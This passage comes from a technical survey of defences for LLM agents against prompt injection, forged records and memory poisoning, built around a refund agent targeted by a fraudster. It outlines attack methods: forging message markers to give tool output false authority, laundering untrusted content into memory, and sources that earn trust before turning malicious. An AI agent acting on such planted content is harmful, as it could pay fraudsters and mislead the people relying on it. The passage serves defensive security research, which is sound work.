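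The hierarchy can still help if the developer uses it to specify which records have authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content that a tool supplies for a task from authority that the system has delegated to the tool. For example, if the system prompt requires the agent to follow the shop's authenticated approval checker, the checker's decision has authority that a log entry reading "a manager approved this" lacks. The software has to set these roles itself because attackers have made tool output look more privileged by imitating the markers that separate messages, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains.

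### Limiting what untrusted data can do

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) enforces such limits outside the model. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request, and a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted data. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL needs no changes to the model.

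*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that takes a similar approach. FIDES gives all data a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that combines the two becomes untrusted. It can hide untrusted results from the planning model so that they don't make everything the model does next untrusted. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Using GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under policy enforcement.

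Neither system has to detect a forgery, which helps when the forgery looks genuine. But protecting the plan isn't enough. Suppose the plan is to find similar cases, ask whether they support approval, and pay if the answer is yes. The second model reads the forged cases and answers "yes", so the agent follows the plan and pays. To prevent this, the policy must also forbid payments that depend on untrusted data.

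FIDES allows exceptions for data in a restricted format, such as a yes-or-no answer. This makes sense for prompt injection, since such an answer has no room for a hidden command. But the exception wouldn't stop the fraudster in the refund case, who needs only a "yes".

The table shows how each method would handle a forged refund case that contains no instruction. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, because the experiments used claims or instructions.

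| Method | What it relies on | Effect on the forged case |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues' weighted vote | Other sources to check against | Reduces its weight if the source has a poor record |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | Agreement, then search rank | Removes it if it is outnumbered, or in a tie if it ranks low |
| Trust weight in Aegis | A label for each channel | Keeps it out, along with honest cases from the same channel |
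| Schuster and colleagues' training | Source names in the text | Reduces the effect of copies, but not of a false name |
| Instruction hierarchy | The role of each message | Little, unless a written rule covers the case |
| CaMeL and FIDES | Labels and a policy on actions | Blocks the payment, but not a wrong answer |

### Keeping the label in memory

An agent's memory needs provenance labels that persist between runs. FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, as *MemLineage* points out, so an agent could retrieve a poisoned note a week later with no label attached. Dash and colleagues found that current agents have no robust way to track where their stored records came from.

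A memory's record has to show where its content came from as well as who wrote it. If the agent summarised the fraudster's support ticket, the agent is the author of that memory, but the content came from a customer's message.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls the loss of provenance "laundering" and describes three ways it happens. The agent can rewrite untrusted text in its own words, a trusted tool can return text that an attacker supplied, or several planted records can appear to confirm each other. In Louck's defence, the software labels each record by the channel it arrived through, and anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted. If an untrusted memory supplies the key detail of an important action, such as who receives a payment, the agent needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval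 of that exact action.

In tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against this one. Louck also checked the design exhaustively in a small formal model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and argued partly by hand that the result extends to larger models of the design. Both results assume that every label is correct on arrival. The guarantee covers only actions, so untrusted memories can still bias an answer.

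For the refund agent, the two confirmations could be the shop's written policy and a manager's entry in the payment system. The agent would then hardly need the past cases, which is probably right for a $640 payment.

Inherited labels create a problem because they spread. Suppose 5% of stored cases are untrusted, the agent retrieves eight for each decision, and every new case inherits the lowest trust among them. The chance that all eight are trusted is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about a third of new cases would start out untrusted. The agent would later retrieve those too, and before long it would trust almost nothing it had learned. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. A system could pass on labels only from the cases that influenced a decision, but Naphade's results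 suggest that asking the model is not a reliable way to identify them.

The label also has to stay outside the text that a model rewrites. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites one study in which condensing an agent's memory kept a claim but erased the limits on who could act on it, and another in which the software recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attack. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a safer format, in which each record has a digital signature, an origin label, an expiry date and rules about when the agent may retrieve it. The signature makes later tampering detectable, but it can't correct a label that was wrong from the start, as when an outsider gets a case into the log through a clerk's account.

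### New sources and trusted ones that turn

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory system that updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule and caps each report's reliability at a level set by its channel. Confident wording can't raise that limit. This limit matters because a separate rating based on wording alone gave confidently phrased falsehoods a reliability of 0.96.

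In a simulation, four trusted reports supported the truth and up to 50 false ones arrived through a channel rated 0.2. The false reports never changed the system's belief, while a simple majority count had switched by the time there were ten. The defence held for any number of reports from channels rated 0.5 or lower, and failed above about 0.55. This is because the ideal weight of a report is zero at a rating of 0.5 and slightly positive just above it, so enough reports from a channel rated above 0.5 will outweigh the trusted ones.

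A low rating also reduces the influence of correct information. When Singh sent correct information through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. When the false reports passed through a trusted tool and took on its rating, the attack succeeded every time. Tracking the reports' true origin stopped the attack again, but Singh only simulated this tracking and hasn't built it.

New sources are hard to rate. One standard estimate of a source's reliability, Laplace's rule of succession, is (correct reports + 1) / (all reports + 2). A new clerk starts at 0.5, which carries no weight in the vote. Three correct reports out of three raise the estimate to 0.80 and the weight to 1.39, and 18 out of 18 raise the estimate to 0.95. Until then, the clerk could be the only person applying a new refund policy correctly and still be outvoted by older records.

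A patient attacker can earn the same rating with 18 accurate reports and then use it to back a false one. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) tested a defence against agents that behave well before turning malicious, and the agents' trust scores fell by 72% after they began adding contradictory content. But the score falls only as evidence accumulates, so an agent still has most of its earned trust when it adds its first false record. Louck's rule of two independent sources limits this damage, because even a source with a perfect record can't confirm an action alone.

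Favouring established institutions isn't always right, either. Schuster and colleagues note that outside interests can capture institutions, and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. Their experiments measured which sources models prefer without assessing whether those preferences are justified. A workable compromise for the refund agent is to let a record raise questions even when it can't authorise a refund. A new clerk's approval shouldn't release $640, but it could prompt the agent to ask a manager whether the policy has changed.
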